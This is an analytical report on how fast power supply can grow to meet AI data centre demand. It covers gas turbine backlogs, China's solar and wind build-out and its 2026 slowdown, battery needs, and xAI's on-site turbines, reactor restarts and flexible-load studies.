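| Maker | Backlog, mid-2026 | Output | Announced expansion |
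|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW, including reservations | 20 GW a year from the third quarter of 2026 | 24 GW a year in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 15–16 GW in 2026 | Capacity for 15 more medium-sized turbines |
| Mitsubishi | 32 or 35 GW | Perhaps 10 GW a year | Double the 2024 level |

The figure for Mitsubishi's output is an estimate that assumes its customers wait about as long as those of Siemens Energy.

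GE Vernova expects to have sold most of its 2030 production and more than half of its 2031 production by the end of 2026. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) reports that the company signed agreements for 52 GW in the first nine months of the year and now expects its total under contract to reach at least 130 GW by year end.

Turbine prices have risen as the backlog has grown. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be nearly 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to ServerNews. Part of the increase comes from customers ordering more small turbines, which cost more per kilowatt, and more of the steam equipment for combined-cycle plants. In October 2025, Utility Dive reported an estimate of $2,500 per kilowatt for American orders, which must be for whole plants, not just turbines. During the boom of 2000, a combined-cycle plant cost $500 to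 $600 per kilowatt, or about $1,000 in today's money.

Data centres have caused less of the backlog than news coverage suggests. They account for about 20% of the capacity GE Vernova has under contract, and the rest is for utilities and other traditional customers in 26 countries. But data centres do affect who gets turbines first. Jaffe reports that Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said many other buyers had put off their decisions because so much capacity had gone to data centres and the United States.

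### Output compared with the old record

The three makers together now produce roughly 45 GW of turbines a year for the whole world. The United States alone probably started up about that much in 2002. About two-thirds of its new gas capacity was in combined-cycle plants, where gas turbines supply two-thirds of the power, so 60 GW of new plants would have contained about 47 GW of gas turbines. Other countries were buying turbines too, so the industry's current output is almost certainly below its record.

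Factories kept much of that capacity long after the bust. In 2017 Siemens estimated that the world's makers could build about 400 large gas turbines a year, while demand was around 110. Even at only 200 MW each, 400 turbines would total 80 GW. The makers then cut back. Siemens announced 6,900 job losses in late 2017, many of them in power generation, and General Electric announced 12,000 in its power business a few weeks later, in December.

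If the announced expansions go ahead, the three companies might produce a little over 60 GW in 2030. That figure assumes about 18 GW from Siemens Energy and 15 GW from Mitsubishi, neither of which has published a plan as precise as GE Vernova's. Output would then be growing by about 9% a year, and at that pace it would pass 80 GW around 2033.

The United States will fall even further short of its record. Levitt and Giuffre expect builders to add 55 to 65 GW of gas plants to the American grid between 2025 and 2030. That is double what they expected before the data centre boom, but the country would still take six years to add as much as it did in 2002.

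### Fear of another bust, or a shortage of castings?

Turbine makers have good reason to be cautious about expanding, because they have twice added or kept capacity for demand that did not last. In October 2025 GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, still saw no case for making more than 20 GW a year, according to Utility Dive. The company's target rose to 24 GW by December and 30 GW by July 2026. The order book changed over those nine months while casting technology hardly did, which is strong evidence that expected demand had been limiting the company's plans.

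Mitsubishi is also cautious. Its chief financial officer, Hiroshi Nishio, said in August that doubling production capacity did not mean the company would immediately seek twice as many orders. An analyst at BNP Paribas thinks GE Vernova's increase to 30 GW depends on how many future orders become firm, according to Jaffe.

Physical limits slow each increase in output. Raising GE Vernova's output from about 3 GW a quarter to 5 GW required new machine tools, with 325 in place by July and about 400 due by the end of the year. The company began hiring about a year ahead so that new workers could train beside experienced staff. The next increase, to 24 GW a year, has to wait until 2028 because the extra castings and forgings arrive in 2027. GE Vernova says it has already secured much of the supply for the increase to 30 GW a year.

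Factory space doesn't seem to be a serious constraint. GE Vernova (2025) planned to get half of the increase from 20 to 24 GW by making more of an older 90 MW model at its plant in Belfort, France, with no new investment. The other half would come from Greenville, South Carolina, where a new labour contract lets managers schedule normal shifts at weekends. Even the 30 GW plan fits inside the existing buildings. This suggests that the industry could expand faster than it plans to, but only with two or three years' notice, and only if the foundries also believed the demand would last. A foundry that doubles its furnaces takes the same risk as the turbine maker, usually without customers' deposits.

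A bust would probably hurt the makers less this time. Customers' down payments are funding GE Vernova's expansion, and most of the buyers are established utilities rather than merchant developers. The company will also need some of the new capacity for overhauls. Its largest and most efficient turbines, the HA models, need a major overhaul about every four years when they run continuously. About 130 are running now, and those under contract would bring the total to about 325. If they all enter service, overhauls will take up a growing share of the factories' work by the mid-2030s.

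More turbines would not lead directly to more power plants, though. Strazik told analysts in April that some buyers chose delivery in 2030 to suit their construction contractors' schedules, according to MarketBeat. Projects also need pipelines and grid connections, and Strazik said GE Vernova doesn't count a reservation as an order until those plans are firm.

### How much gas power the factories could supply by 2030

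GE Vernova says that installing and testing a heavy-duty gas turbine can take 18 months after it ships. A turbine that takes that long must ship by about the middle of 2029 to be running by the end of 2030.

If output rises steadily towards the announced targets, the three makers should ship about 150 GW of turbines from mid-2026 to mid-2029. About 40 GW of this comes from expansion since the start of 2026, and more than half of that from GE Vernova's most recent expansion. Most of the turbines from the later expansions will start generating electricity after 2030.

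If the makers' figures count only the gas turbines, and 70% of those go into combined-cycle plants, 150 GW of turbines would correspond to about 200 GW of power plants. At the 58% capacity factor of efficient American gas plants, the combined-cycle plants would deliver a little over 90 average GW. The rest would run mainly at peak demand and add little. Nearly all of these plants would start up from 2028 to 2030, adding about 30 average GW a year before subtracting plant closures.

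That is about a third of the growth in world electricity demand in 2025. It is also nearly three times what the IEA expects all data centres to add each year, but data centres will not get all of it. If their share were a fifth, as it is at GE Vernova, they would get about 6 average GW a year from new large turbines. In RAND's extrapolation, AI needs 60 average GW a year between 2027 and 2030, twice what these plants could deliver if they all served AI.

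### Smaller machines

Buyers who cannot wait can turn to substitutes such as aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from jet engines and mostly produce between 30 and 100 MW. They are less efficient than a combined-cycle plant, but an owner can have one running about six months after delivery. GE Vernova took orders for 61 of them in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 52 heavy-duty machines. Strazik described customers who use aeroderivatives until their large turbines arrive in the early 2030s. Aeroderivatives face the same shortage of castings, because their blades come from the same kind of foundry and compete for capacity with blades for new airliners.

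Reciprocating engines, which burn gas in cylinders like a car engine, avoid that problem because they need no single-crystal parts. They start within minutes, and the best are about as efficient as a large gas turbine without its steam section. The largest produce about 20 MW, so a 1 GW plant needs at least fifty, and each needs regular maintenance. Several companies, including Caterpillar and Wärtsilä, make them and could expand production without waiting for the blade foundries.

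Fuel cells convert gas to electricity by a chemical reaction, without burning it. The leading supplier, Bloom Energy, said in 2025 that it would double its factory capacity to 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. GE Vernova is developing its own fuel cells, using a sprayed coating process that it expects to be cheaper than the usual ceramic manufacturing. In December 2025 Strazik thought a commercial product was one to two years away and mass production two to three years away. The main uncertainty is how long the cells last, which the company was still testing in July 2026. GE Vernova's fuel cells are therefore unlikely to add much power before 2028 or 2029.

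Nobody knows how much these smaller machines could supply together. Strazik said he could see the industry's heavy-duty capacity clearly for the next six years, but found it harder to tell how much smaller equipment would reach the market. Each gigawatt of these machines also supports less demand when they are a data centre's only supply. The IEA calculates that such a site needs 30 to 70% more gas-fired capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load.

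## Solar and wind construction in China

China added 315 GW of solar capacity and 119 GW of wind in 2025, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). No country has ever added so much generating capacity in a year. Solar construction then fell by half in 2026, although panels remained cheap and plentiful. China's solar factories can make far more panels than the world installs, whereas a buyer who orders a large gas turbine today may wait until the 2030s.

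### The record to the end of 2025

Developers installed about 80% of China's present solar fleet between 2021 and 2025. China added 87 GW of solar capacity in 2022, a record at the time, according to PV Tech's *China shatters records with 142.6GW of PV from January to October* (2023). It added 277 GW in 2024 and 315 GW in 2025, and the government later raised the 2025 figure to 317 GW. Wind additions rose from 79 GW in 2024 to 119 GW in 2025.

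The solar capacity figures are AC ratings. Ember puts the DC rating of the panels added in 2025 at 378 GW. The table combines official capacity figures with Ember's data on output and demand. China used 10,573 TWh of electricity in 2025, or 7.5 MWh per person.

| China, 2025 | Solar | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity added (AC) | 315 GW | 119 GW |
| Total capacity at year end | 1,200 GW | 640 GW |
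| Output | 1,175 TWh | 1,135 TWh |
| Rise in output | 336 TWh | 138 TWh |
| Rise in average gigawatts | 38 | 16 |
| Rise as a share of 2024 electricity demand | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Rise per person | 238 kWh | 98 kWh |

Solar and wind added 54 average GW, more than the 48 average GW that China's whole power system gained in 2007, during the coal boom. They met 94% of the growth in Chinese demand. But China's system is now about three times as large as it was in 2007, so the addition was 4.7% of existing supply. The French reactor programme of the 1980s added supply about twice as fast relative to existing supply, and over a quarter faster per person.

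Chinese developers connected 92.92 GW of solar capacity in May 2025, the peak month, according to TaiyangNews' *China Adds 50.9 GW AC Of Solar In First 4 Months*. That is 3 GW a day, and more than China added in all of 2022. Chinese solar plants ran at a capacity factor of about 13% in 2025, so May's additions would generate 12 GW on average. The IEA expects the world's data centres to add about that much demand in a year.

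Developers could not have kept up that pace. They were trying to finish plants before pricing rules changed at the start of June, and many must have begun building months earlier. Additions had been 45 GW in April and fell to 14 GW in June, according to *Chart*, Patel's (2026) analysis of official data for Carbon Brief. April and May together provided 44% of the year's new solar capacity.

### Factories built ahead of demand

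Making a solar panel takes four main steps. A chemical plant purifies silicon into polysilicon. A second factory melts the polysilicon, grows it into crystals and slices them into thin wafers. A third turns the wafers into cells, which produce the current, and a fourth wires the cells together behind glass to make a module, the finished panel. TaiyangNews' *CPIA* (2026) gives figures from the China Photovoltaic Industry Association (CPIA) for annual production capacity at each step.

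| Chinese factory capacity | End of 2020 | End of 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 0.46 million tons | 3.5 million tons | 50% |
| Wafers | 240 GW | 1,500 GW | 44% |
| Cells | 201 GW | 1,400 GW | 47% |
| Modules | 244 GW | 1,100 GW | 35% |

Even module capacity, the smallest of the three measured in gigawatts, was 1,100 GW, nearly three times what China installed in 2025 and 1.7 times what the world installed. If customers had bought that many panels and installed them at average sites, the panels would generate about 130 GW on average, a third more than the growth in world electricity demand that year.

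Some of the factory capacity is probably obsolete. Almost all Chinese cells now use a more efficient design, n-type, that had less than a tenth of the market in early 2021. Production lines built for older cells may still count towards the total even if nobody would buy what they make. For forecasting, the growth rates matter more than the total. Cell capacity doubled in less than two years, and then doubled again, in ordinary commercial conditions and with human workers.

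China's solar manufacturing capacity grew ahead of demand partly by accident. *China's solar capacity surpasses coal, reshaping the nation's energy mix* (2026), published in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, reports that the industry made half the world's solar cells in 2010 but sold over 70% of its products to Europe and the United States and imported more than 90% of its polysilicon. When Western governments began anti-dumping investigations in 2011, many manufacturers lost their markets and some closed.

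From 2012 the Chinese government absorbed the surplus by creating demand at home. It issued national guidelines for solar power in 2013, and in 2015 it started a "top runner" programme to bring better technology into use. In 2021 developers began building very large solar and wind bases in the deserts. This demand gave the factories a market for their panels as they expanded, and panel prices fell as output rose.

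The same thing happened on a larger scale after 2020. CPIA consultant Wang Bohua counted more than 250 solar policies in five years and described a surge in factory building from 2021 to 2023. Oversupply, falling prices and idle production lines followed, and several companies reported losses in 2024 and 2025. Panel buyers benefited at the expense of the manufacturers' shareholders and lenders. An industry that had to earn normal profits throughout would probably have built fewer factories, as the cautious turbine makers have.

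### Many small sites at once

China could install hundreds of gigawatts of solar panels in a year because the work was spread over a huge number of sites. Of the 317 GW in the revised total for 2025, 164 GW went into large plants and 153 GW into distributed systems, according to SMM's *NEA* (2026). Distributed systems are close to the customers, mostly on roofs. Households accounted for about 46 GW of them, which is about 1.5 million roofs even at a generous 30 kW per house.

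None of these sites needed a reactor vessel or a set of single-crystal blades, and a delay at one did not hold up the others. A rooftop system takes days to install. A large solar farm usually takes months, but its owner can connect it in sections. In February 2025, the government announced the new pricing rules less than four months before they took effect, and developers connected 138 GW in the last two months before the deadline. Some of those plants were already under way, but a coal or nuclear developer could not have responded to such a deadline.

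Short construction times make fast growth much easier. If a fleet doubles every year and each plant takes six months to build, the capacity under construction has to be only 41% of the capacity in operation. If the plants are reactors that take six years to build, it has to be 63 times the capacity in operation.

The state also removed much of the financial risk. Until June 2025, solar and wind plants received a fixed price for their electricity, so lenders could predict a project's income. State-owned power companies own many of the large plants and borrow from state-owned banks. Provincial governments have targets for renewable electricity and control much of the land. Patel attributes the spikes in installations in December 2024 and December 2025 partly to deadlines in the five-year plans.

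The rest of the world could not yet build solar at China's rate per person. In 2025, China added about 270 watts of panels per person. The same rate worldwide would take about 2,200 GW of panels a year, twice what Chinese module factories can make. China has over 80% of the world's module manufacturing capacity, according to People's Daily, so factories elsewhere would not make up the difference.

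### The slowdown of 2026

China added 110.83 GW of solar capacity in the first nine months of 2026, down from 240.27 GW a year earlier, according to *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026). It added another 12.86 GW in October, according to *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026). The ten-month total of about 124 GW is 51% lower than in the same period of 2025.

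The comparison exaggerates the fall because the 2025 figure includes the rush to beat the deadline. Bernreuter Research's *Solar demand in China slightly recovers after slump in spring* therefore compares each quarter with the same quarter two years before. On that basis, installations were still down, but the decline shrank each quarter from the third quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. In October 2026, China added slightly more than the 12.6 GW it added in October 2025 and slightly less than the 13.6 GW it added in October 2023.

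China's total solar capacity reached 1.33 TW at the end of October 2026, 16.3% more than a year earlier, according to National Business Daily's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). At the end of 2025, year-on-year growth was 35.4%. The doubling time implied by these growth rates rose from 2.3 to 4.6 years in ten months.

Despite the slower growth, solar overtook coal as China's largest power source by capacity. At the end of July, solar had 1,286 GW and coal 1,285 GW, according to Yicai Global's *China's Solar Power Capacity Soars 40,000-Fold in 16 Years* (2026). Coal plants generated almost five times as much electricity as solar plants in 2025.

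Wind capacity rose from 640 GW to 710 GW between January and October 2026, about the same increase as in those months of 2025. By the end of October, solar and wind additions together had almost reached the government's target of 200 GW for 2026. In June, David Fishman of the Lantau Group, an energy consultancy, had told Carbon Brief that the target would be difficult to reach.

### Why solar construction fell

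Before June 2025, new solar plants had a guaranteed fixed price for their power. New plants now sell at market prices, and only a limited amount of capacity in each province gets a contract for difference. The contract pays the plant when the market price is below an agreed "strike price" and takes money back when it is above. Strike prices have so far been much lower than the old guaranteed tariffs. Plants without a contract have to find their own buyers.

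The change hurt solar more than wind because all solar plants in a region produce during the same hours, which pushes down the midday price when they have the most to sell. Analysts at Galaxy Securities point out in Huanqiu's *2025年全国风光发电量同比增长25%,风光装机增速分化* (2026) that wind output is more spread out. Wind faced the same reform and kept growing in 2026, which fits this explanation.

Fishman called it a major oversimplification to blame the slowdown in construction on falling demand for solar power. In his view, developers and banks were still working out how to finance plants without guaranteed income. Most provinces finished their detailed rules only in late 2025, so investors had little time to adjust. If he is right, construction should recover as investors gain experience.

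CPIA expects a partial recovery. It forecasts 180 to 240 GW of new solar capacity in 2026, 265 to 300 GW in 2028 and 270 to 320 GW in 2030. Reaching the low end for 2026 would require adding 56 GW in November and December, a little less than China added in those months of 2025. Even the high end for 2030 is barely above the 2025 record, so the industry itself doesn't expect Chinese installations to resume exponential growth this decade.

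A shortage of panels did not contribute to the slowdown. China exported 37 GW of modules in March 2026, about four times what it installed at home that month. Exporters were rushing to ship in March before a tax rebate changed, but exports were still 22 GW in September, according to *China's Solar Module Exports Rebound 45% In September 2026* (Bhambhani, 2026).

### Capacity that the grid does not fully use

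China's total generating capacity was 4.16 TW at the end of October 2026, 10.9% more than a year earlier. But the average plant ran for 2,406 hours in the first ten months, 214 hours (8%) fewer than in the same months of 2025, which offset most of the gain from the added capacity. Average running hours had already fallen by 312 in 2025, to 3,119, according to Xinhua Silk Road.

Some of this decline is inevitable as solar and wind grow, because they run for fewer hours than the average plant even in good conditions. Coal plants also run less when solar and wind replace part of their output. But solar and wind plants also produce less per gigawatt than before. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's CO2 climbs 2% in early 2026*, found that the average capacity factor of Chinese solar fell by 19% between 2022 and 2025, and that of wind by 10%. Weather cannot explain these declines, because sun and wind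 conditions improved slightly over the period.

Output growth fell further behind capacity growth in the first quarter of 2026. Solar capacity was 33% higher than a year earlier, but solar output rose by only 18%. Wind capacity was 23% higher, but wind output rose by only about 1%. If capacity factors had been stable, Chinese output from all low-carbon sources would have risen by 170 TWh, more than the 120 TWh growth in demand. It rose by 60 TWh, and coal and gas plants supplied the rest of the demand growth.

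Myllyvirta attributes most of the loss to curtailment, in which grid operators tell plants to produce less than they could. He estimates that solar and wind plants could have generated an extra 170 TWh in that quarter if curtailment had stayed at its earlier rate. That is an average of 79 GW, twice the growth in Chinese solar output in 2025. Official statistics show far less curtailment, partly because they leave out losses linked to market trading and grid-connection conditions.

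His estimate may be too high. He used past output and weather to model how much plants should produce, and counted most of the shortfall as curtailment. New systems in worse positions, such as shaded or badly angled roofs, would also produce less than the model predicts. But the largest losses were in Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang and Liaoning, northern provinces where many coal plants have to keep running in winter to heat cities. This suggests that curtailment accounts for much of the shortfall.

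Myllyvirta attributes curtailment mainly to contracts and weak incentives rather than a shortage of power lines. Coal plants sell most of their electricity under long contracts for fixed amounts at fixed prices, so they gain nothing by reducing output when the sun shines. Provinces mostly trade electricity through annual contracts, which makes it hard to send a sudden surplus to a neighboring province. Storage operators also have little incentive to use their batteries well. In a model of the 2023 power system, flexible operation nearly eliminated the need for curtailment.

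If this is correct, China could gain a lot of electricity without building anything, by changing contracts and operating rules. The government has called for more electricity trade between provinces and for coal plants to be more flexible, but has also asked for a "reasonable" pace of new construction to match what provincial grids can handle. State Grid, which runs the network in most of the country, plans to invest 4 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years. It expects to connect about 200 GW of new solar and wind capacity a year in its territory, less than half of what China added in 2025.

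### Constant power from solar and batteries

Data centres need power day and night, so the average output of new solar panels overstates how many data centres they can supply. Ember's *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* calculated what it takes to supply a constant load of 1 GW from solar panels and batteries alone.

The load uses 24 GWh a day. In a very sunny place such as Las Vegas, 5 GW of panels produce about that much on an average day. The battery has to supply the load from sunset to sunrise, which can be 15 hours in winter. Batteries last longer if they don't charge and discharge completely, so the calculation uses a 17 GWh battery, as Carbon Brief's *How solar panels and batteries can now run close to 24/365* explains.

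Cloudy days are harder to cover than nights. With a sixth gigawatt of panels and the same battery, the system could supply 97% of the load over the year in Las Vegas and 99% in Muscat, but only 62% in Birmingham. Another plant would have to supply the missing 3% in Las Vegas, which equals eleven days of demand. More panels and batteries could fill the gap, but Ember considers this probably uneconomic. *Solar and batteries can power the world*, a separate worldwide calculation, adds backup fuel to the system and finds the combination cheaper in most places than running on fuel alone.

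Most of China is less sunny than Las Vegas. At 2025's capacity factor of 13%, the 315 GW (AC) of new solar capacity, with 378 GW (DC) of panels, would generate 41 GW on average. Generating an average of 1 GW takes a little over 9 GW of panels, or about 10 GW including battery losses. Using desert sites in the northwest or reducing curtailment would lower this figure. At average sites, the panels would produce too much in summer and too little in winter, so the load would depend more heavily on other plants.

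The table applies both ratios to China's record year, the latest twelve months, and the amount its module factories could make. The 186 GW AC for the latest twelve months is converted to DC using the 2025 ratio of 1.2.

| | Panels per year (DC) | Constant load in very sunny places | Constant load at average Chinese sites | Batteries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed in 2025 | 378 GW | 63 GW | 38 GW | 640–1,070 GWh |
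| Installed November 2025 to October 2026 | about 220 GW | 37 GW | 22 GW | 380–630 GWh |
| Module factory capacity | 1,100 GW | 183 GW | 110 GW | 1,870–3,120 GWh |

Batteries would run short long before solar panels did. The world added about 247 GWh of battery storage in 2025, according to *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'* (Lempriere, 2026). At 17 GWh per gigawatt of constant load, that is enough for 14.5 GW. Annual additions grew by 46% in 2025. At that pace, in about four years they would reach 1,070 GWh, enough for all the panels China installed in its record year.

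Cost is less of an obstacle than it was. Reported battery prices in Saudi tenders in early 2025 were as low as $72 per kWh, so 17 GWh would cost $1.2 billion. Panels cost around 10 cents a watt according to Solar Battery Atlas, an online model of constant loads in 5,000 regions, so 6 GW would cost $0.6 billion before installation. Gas plants in the United States now cost about $2.5 billion per gigawatt, plus fuel.

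RAND's extrapolation for AI is 60 average GW a year. Meeting it with solar and batteries alone would take nearly as many panels as China installed in 2025, placed in very sunny deserts, and four times the battery storage that the world added that year. China would need fewer batteries if its coal plants, which stand idle more than half the time, ran at night. But its new solar and wind output already goes to other customers, whose demand grew by 57 average GW in 2025.

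## How AI data centres have found power since 2024

AI companies can pay more for electricity than almost any earlier buyer, and they want it within months. Their efforts since 2024, mostly in the United States, show how far money can speed up power supply. Some companies have built gas-fired plants for their own data centres, while others have paid to reopen closed reactors or bought power from plants already running.

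Delay costs these companies far more than electricity does. AI data centres can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt in revenue, before expenses, according to an energy-data firm's estimate in Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. At that rate, a 1 GW data centre's revenue would match the $2.5 billion cost of a 1 GW gas plant in about three months, which explains why owners accept inefficient generators that can start soon.

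### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which SpaceX bought in 2026, was the first to power a major AI data centre this way. In 2024 it turned an empty appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into the Colossus 1 data centre. The grid could reportedly supply only 8 MW at first, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), so xAI installed gas turbines, which eventually totalled 422 MW.

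The first mobile generators arrived at xAI's Colossus 1 in June 2024, and the first group of chips started up in September, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. By Ostrovsky's account, the site reached 140 MW in 122 days. Satellite images suggest that the grid connection has since grown to about 300 MW. xAI has removed most of the turbines, leaving twelve with a combined capacity of 198 MW. Colossus 1 therefore used on-site generation mainly while it waited for grid power.

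Colossus 2, a larger data centre nearby, had no grid power in May 2026. Its electricity came from turbines at a former power station in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. The table shows how fast xAI added temporary turbines there.

| Date | Temporary turbines | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 18 | |
| Late 2025 | 27 | 495 MW |
| Mid-May 2026 | 59 | about 1,300 MW |
| July 2026 | 69 | about 1,775 MW |

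Capacity at Southaven grew by nearly 1.3 GW in just over half a year. By comparison, the 1,086 MW Kyger Creek coal plant, an urgent government priority in the 1950s, took 28 months from contract to first power. The Southaven machines were much quicker to install because they came on trailers and needed little assembly.

Not all other buyers could do the same, because some of xAI's speed came from securing machines that other customers might have used. According to Cleanview, one rental company, Solaris, had committed about 1,140 MW to xAI, two-thirds of its order book. In April 2026 SpaceX also agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion.

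The turbines also waste fuel, since a combined-cycle plant can be about 1.5 times as efficient. Mississippi's environmental regulator let the turbines run for up to a year without air permits because they were portable. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP sued, alleging that xAI and a subsidiary installed and started 27 turbines between August and December 2025 without mandatory permits (NAACP, 2026). The case depends on whether dozens of portable machines on one site legally count as a single power plant.

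xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without the turbines. In June the US Department of Justice asked the court to dismiss the suit, citing AI innovation and national security. Residents have brought a separate case over the noise.

The state had issued a permit in March for a permanent plant of 41 turbines with a total capacity of about 1,200 MW. At least 27 of them were under construction in July, when the first temporary turbines were reaching their one-year limit. The state and an xAI affiliate then agreed that 13 of the temporary turbines could run until the end of 2026 and that the rest would retire in stages, the newest as late as July 2027. xAI has also ordered five large turbines from Doosan Enerbility, with a total capacity of 1,900 MW.

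### Larger campuses

SpaceX announced two more campuses in November 2026, at a cost of over $74 billion. Occhino (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX is betting $74 billion on AI data centers* that the one at Starbase in southern Texas would generate all its own electricity. On 16 November, Texas issued an air permit for 35 gas turbines totalling 750 MW. The permit allows them to emit up to 248 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, a tenth of what the NAACP estimated for 33 of the temporary turbines at Southaven.

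Brownsville removed the site from its city limits at SpaceX's request, after the company offered $220 million for water projects. Starbase, the city that grew up around SpaceX's launch site, then annexed the land, so Brownsville's 90-day moratorium on data centres does not apply. But county commissioners voted 3–2 against continuing talks on a ten-year tax exemption.

The second campus, in Arizona, would draw 6 GW from the grid. That is nearly two-thirds of the record peak demand of Arizona Public Service, a utility with about 1.5 million customers. A nearby coal and gas plant would have to grow from about 1 GW to more than 6 GW, and the application lists $3.6 billion of grid upgrades. A project this size cannot rely on rented turbines, and it will face the same queue for large turbines as any utility.

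SpaceX had 3.6 GW of data centre capacity under construction in November and was aiming for about 13 GW in 2027, according to *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026). The analysts think the target is possible and have identified sites for more than 9 GW. If SpaceX succeeds, it alone will add slightly more capacity in a year than Anthropic's estimate implies for the whole American AI industry.

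Developers plan far more on-site gas power than they are likely to finish this decade. *How AI is powered* (2026), by the campaign group Better Data Center Project, counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centres. The IEA tracked such projects in the United States with satellite images and found that about a fifth had begun clearing land or building. It estimates that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

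An isolated data centre needs 30 to 70% more capacity than its demand. If the 15 to 27 GW includes this reserve, it could serve about 9 to 21 GW of demand.

AI servers are also hard for a small power system to supply, because their demand can repeatedly swing by more than half of its rated level within a second. Batteries can absorb these swings, and the IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030. The IEA doubts that on-site gas will generally supply data centres sooner than the grid while turbines are scarce, and finds that most developers would still prefer a grid connection.

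### Restarting closed reactors

A closed reactor already has a building, cooling water and a strong grid connection, so restarting it avoids most of the work of building a new one. Owners are reviving three in the United States. The dates in the last column are the targets they gave in 2025.

| Reactor | Capacity | Closed | Main buyer | Target for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 800 MW | 2022 | Rural electricity cooperatives | End of 2025 |
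| Crane, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | 2019 | Microsoft | 2027 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | 2020 | Google | Early 2029 |

Crane, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, stands beside the reactor that partly melted down in 1979. Restarting it costs about $1.6 billion, or $1,900 per kilowatt, according to Orrerie's *The Power Bill*. The federal government offered a loan of up to $1.52 billion for Palisades, also about $1,900 per kilowatt. Both figures are below the $2,500 per kilowatt that a new gas plant now costs, and nuclear fuel is cheaper than gas.

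The three reactors have a combined capacity of 2.25 GW. At the usual American capacity factor, they would deliver about 2 GW on average, or 0.4% of national supply. At the growth rate in Anthropic's estimate, American AI's power demand would grow by that amount in about three months.

Few other closed reactors could be restarted. American utilities closed thirteen between 2013 and 2022, and demolition is well advanced at most of the other ten. A restart is possible only if the pressure vessel and other major parts are still sound, and even Palisades, the most recently closed, needed repairs to its steam generators. Once the suitable reactors are running again, any further nuclear plants will have to be newly built.

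### Buying power from plants that already run

Technology companies have also signed long contracts to buy power from operating reactors. Amazon agreed in 2025 to buy up to 1.9 GW from Talen's Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, and Meta agreed to buy the output of the 1.1 GW Clinton reactor in Illinois for twenty years from 2027. An essay by mariohsouto (2026) describes such deals as rational for each buyer, because firm power is scarce and competitors want it too.

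These contracts mostly change who gets the electricity. When Amazon takes Susquehanna's output, the previous customers need power from elsewhere, and a gas or coal plant probably runs for more hours. Clinton is a partial exception because its state subsidies were due to end in 2027, and the reactor might have closed without a new buyer.

Amazon first wanted to connect its data centre directly to the Susquehanna plant. Other utilities objected that the data centre would benefit from the grid without paying its share, and in November 2024 federal regulators rejected an expansion of the arrangement. Under the 2025 contract, Amazon will receive the power through the grid.

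Cryptocurrency mines are another source, since they already have land, substations and permission to draw large amounts of power. In 2024 the bitcoin miner Core Scientific agreed to convert about 500 MW of its capacity for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. The buildings need extensive work. A mine can run in a simple air-cooled shed and stop at any time, but AI chips need more powerful cooling, fast data links and steadier power. The EIA estimated in early 2024 that cryptocurrency mining used between 0.6 and 2.3% of American electricity, so converting every mine would free an average of 3 to 12 GW.

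Aluminium smelters could free less power. In 1944 the United States freed a useful amount of electricity by cutting aluminium production, but its smelters now make only about 0.7 million tonnes a year. At roughly 15,000 kWh per tonne, closing all of them would release an average of 1.2 GW. The sites of closed smelters can still be valuable for their grid connections, which is why bitcoin miners moved in beside an old Alcoa smelter at Rockdale, Texas.

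### Flexible demand

The largest source of spare power is the existing grid outside peak hours. Utilities build enough plants and lines to meet demand on the hottest summer afternoons and coldest winter mornings, and much of this equipment stands idle the rest of the year. A data centre could use this spare capacity if it cut its consumption during the few hours of peak demand.

In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand American grids could take on these terms. They collected hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid regions that together cover about 95% of the national peak. For each region, they took the highest summer and winter peaks as the most it could serve. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted any demand above the seasonal peak as energy the new customers would have to give up. They increased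 the new load until this lost energy reached a chosen share of what the customers would use at full power all year.

The grids could take 76 GW of new load with a limit of 0.25%, 98 GW with a limit of 0.5%, and 126 GW with a limit of 1%. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, summarises the result as roughly 100 GW that could connect soon without new power plants or grid upgrades. That is twice what Anthropic expects American AI to need by 2028.

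The lost energy, a quarter of one per cent of a year's use, equals only 22 hours at full power. Most events would require only a partial cut, so the reductions would be spread over more hours but be less disruptive. The average event lasted 1.7 hours. At annual revenue of $11 million per megawatt, the data centre would lose about $27,500 per megawatt each year, while connecting a year earlier would bring in 400 times as much.

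Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* argues that AI work is much easier to pause or move between sites than most of what data centres do today. Training runs can save their progress and resume later. Mytton's *AI Energy* calls the idea "intriguing but impractical", even for training, and Ostrovsky points out that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. Owners could instead keep the chips running by switching to batteries or on-site gas turbines when grid demand peaks, which would also give the turbines a use once the site is connected to the grid.

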